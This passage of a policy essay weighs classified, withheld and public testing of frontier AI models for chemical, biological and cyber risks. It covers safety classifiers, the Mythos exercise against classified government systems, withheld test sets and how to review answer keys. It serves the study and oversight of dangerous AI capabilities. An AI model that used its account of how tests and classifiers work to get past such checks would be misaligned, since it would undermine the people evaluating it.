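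Biology also has no barrier as high as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. The nearest equivalent is probably the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes part of its plan for American biosecurity to such screening, but most of the plan deals with detecting an outbreak, identifying who caused it, and recovering. An attacker needs skill as well as DNA, but a capable one could be ready much sooner than someone who had to produce plutonium. A year of secret red-teaming followed by a filter that only flags conversations would therefore be too slow.

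### Chemistry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already provides a public list of dangerous chemicals. Its three schedules cover chemicals that member states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and closely related substances with few other uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities for ordinary purposes but that someone could misuse. A developer can build a basic chemical classifier from these schedules without the government's help.

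The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules are less useful than the NNSA's indicators in one respect, because they list substances rather than signs of a worrying conversation. A student might mention a Schedule 1 agent in an essay about the First World War, while someone trying to make one might discuss only equipment and common ingredients. Because no list of substances could ever be complete, the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule.

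Governments also know things that the schedules leave out. The treaty lets member states keep small amounts of chemical agents for research on protection, and their defence laboratories learn from this research which agents defeat a gas mask or resist treatment. Such knowledge can stay unpublished for a long time. In 2018 a nerve agent from the Novichok family poisoned several people in the English city of Salisbury. Some governments had known about these agents for decades, but the treaty's members added them to Schedule 1 only in 2019.

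A classified test would be most useful for chemical agents that appear on no public list. If a model proposed one, a civilian chemist might dismiss it or be unable to judge it, while a defence laboratory might recognise it. Civilian chemists can write the questions and mark the answers for agents already on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

The government and Anthropic have done less visible testing in chemistry than in biology. In November 2025, Anthropic monitored conversations for chemical risks and relied on partners to assess the models, but ran no chemical weapons tests of its own. It has since begun testing, but the *Review of the CB risk determination* found that only three experts had given feedback on whether Mythos 5.1 could help with a chemical weapon. In October 2026 the AI company Scale released DualChem, a chemistry test made with the Commerce Department's AI centre.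 FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the test is meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. Working with a private company and releasing the result is much closer to the biology approach than to the NNSA's.

Chemical weapons require ingredients and production equipment that authorities have some chance of noticing, but they are much easier to make than nuclear weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained chemists, made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. A chatbot could plausibly replace part of that training, so a chemical classifier would need to block some answers as well as flag them.

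### Cybersecurity

The government has adopted classified testing most fully in cybersecurity. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created the voluntary testing programme and gave officials 60 days to develop its classified hacking tests. Biden's memorandum had already required the NSA to build classified cyber tests, so either the agency hadn't finished or the new administration wanted something different. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in August that the threshold for concern was classified too. The framework itself was unclassified, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the White House would not publish it.

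Intelligence agencies keep secret some software flaws that nobody has fixed. American officials use a formal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. But testers can find out whether a model can hack without secret information, by checking whether its attack on a practice computer works. Anthropic and outside specialists built challenges for Opus 4.5 that were meant to be much harder than the public ones, and published the results. According to The Next Web (2026), the company's later Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

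Secret cyber knowledge also goes out of date, unlike facts about plutonium, which are still as true as they were in 1945. A browser flaw stops being useful once enough people install the update that fixes it. If the NSA built a test around 50 secret flaws, it would have to keep replacing the ones that other researchers found. It would also have to leave Americans exposed to the flaws for as long as the test used them.

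Officials have a better reason for secrecy when the computers under attack are themselves classified. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. Later that month an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on a testing exercise and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

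The two accounts differ a great deal, because finding a security flaw is easier than using it to break into a system. The Next Web points out that the milder account depends on a single anonymous source and doesn't claim that anyone compromised a real system. Without a published report, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth, or how well a skilled human team would have done in the same exercise. The comparison with humans matters because more than 100 security specialists wrote to the administration that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so.

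Secrecy served a different purpose in this exercise than in the NNSA's tests. The NNSA keeps its questions secret because the right answers are secret. With Mythos, the agencies had to protect the systems under test, and the model's findings became new secrets because they described weaknesses in those systems. The agencies could fix those weaknesses, so they benefited from the exercise regardless of what it revealed about the model. They had good reason to classify the details, but that reason doesn't apply to tests on ordinary commercial software.

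Findings about ordinary software have to reach many more people than nuclear findings do. The NNSA can help by telling one developer what to filter, but a flaw in widely used software remains dangerous until thousands of companies, hospitals and local governments install a fix, and almost none of them have staff with security clearances. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos, but that even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants, had no access to it. Trump's June order created a clearing house to check software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order also lets officials share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

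A filter modelled on the nuclear classifier would work worst in cybersecurity. Security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, so they rely on the same help that criminals ask for. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily disabled both models for everyone. Security specialists protested that this took away some of their best defensive tools. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that the restrictions also affected the NSA, which was supposed to be judging such models.

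A list of warning signs for cyberattacks can describe suspicious behaviour, such as scanning someone else's network, but it can't name unfixed software flaws without becoming a guide for attackers. No physical barrier gives the authorities time to act on a flag either, since an attacker can use working code within minutes.

### When the company discovers the secret

A different kind of case became public in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

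In this case the company had the information first, and the government had to ask for it to be kept secret. The Atomic Energy Act makes weapons data secret from the moment it is created, but no law does the same for discoveries in cryptography, and the executive order on classification doesn't normally cover private research. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked the developers to pause this line of work and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

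Secrecy could only help for a limited time, because two companies had found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same, in China or anywhere else. The remedy was a public warning to switch to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses. The NSA gave one in early December, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The government can't solve the problem of nuclear secrets this way, because the physics behind nuclear weapons can't be replaced.

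### Test sets that are withheld but not classified

Testers can get much of the benefit of secrecy without security clearances. If developers can see the questions, the answers may end up in a model's training data, and the model's score will then overstate what it can do. Keeping the questions private is enough to prevent this.

In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part, launched a platform that works this way, called AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). Developers submit models, the institute tests them on unseen data, and everyone can compare the scores. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, the institute protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information but publishes the results. Outside organisations can also contribute test data, so a university laboratory could in principle supply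 difficult questions and learn how the leading models did on them without publishing the questions.

AITE's design would suit biology and chemistry well, although it doesn't test for dangerous abilities. Its first tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and NIST will accept only a few more in the first phase. With the same design, scientists without clearances could write biology and chemistry questions and check one another's answers under a confidentiality agreement, and the public would see the scores. Developers already do something similar. The virology questions on which Opus 4.5 scored 48% come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the leading companies share them through the Frontier Model Forum.

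A version that tests dangerous capabilities would need tighter rules. NIST would have to limit submissions and round the scores so that developers couldn't use them to reconstruct the answer key. A leaked biology question could also do some harm by itself. SecureBio deals with this in another set of questions by asking about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, on the theory that a model that does well might also be able to help with dangerous ones. Opus 4.5 scored 52% on this set, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a sample of it. But Anthropic says it doesn't know what score should cause concern, because nobody has established how skill with harmless organisms translates into skill with weapons.

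Withholding information protects it less than classifying it does. People who leak controlled unclassified information generally face milder penalties, and the computers that hold it are easier to break into. Withholding is probably enough for questions that any good virologist could have written, but it would be a poor way to protect intelligence about a foreign weapons programme, because a leak could expose the source.

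### Who would find the mistakes

Anthropic's claim that others can replicate the nuclear partnership is most convincing for the exchange that produced the classifier. That exchange requires only that the government know something useful that developers don't, even if most of the field is public. This is true to some extent in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Companies could also use synthetic prompts to protect their users' data, as in the nuclear work.

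The case for copying the classified test itself is much weaker, because classification would shut out most of the people able to find its errors. Suppose an answer key contains a mistake and each expert who reads it has a 10% chance of noticing. Five cleared reviewers working independently would catch it about 41% of the time, and fifty outside reviewers would catch it more than 99% of the time. The real gap may be larger, since five colleagues from one agency are likely to share blind spots. In nuclear weapons design there may not be fifty suitable outsiders, so secrecy excludes few useful reviewers. In biology there are thousands, many of them foreign citizens who could not normally get an American clearance.

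The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres review the cyber tests. It argues that the centres have no stake in the outcome because they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government funds them, however, and most of those the federation names have long worked for the agencies whose tests they would judge. They would probably find technical mistakes but might be reluctant to report that an agency had set the wrong threshold.

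Secrecy can also hide how the government uses the results. Trump's order rules out interpreting its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing of new models. But VandeHei reports, without naming sources, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares the NSA's vetting to a secret regulatory regime. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, had raised concerns about accountability within weeks of the order, while accepting that few people would object to measures such as strengthening the government's own computers. A developer that thinks a classified test has misjudged its model can't ask independent scientists to review the evidence, and its customers can't tell whether a real danger or a faulty test question delayed the model.

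It would be better to classify individual questions than whole tests. A biology test might have 180 unclassified but withheld questions, written and checked by uncleared scientists, and 20 secret questions based on intelligence, seen only by cleared testers. The government could then compare how a series of models did on each part. If the models ranked in the same order on both, the secret questions would be adding little and officials could drop most of them. If a model did much better on the secret questions than officials expected from its unclassified score, they would have found a danger that the unclassified questions missed and a specific reason to keep the secret ones classified.
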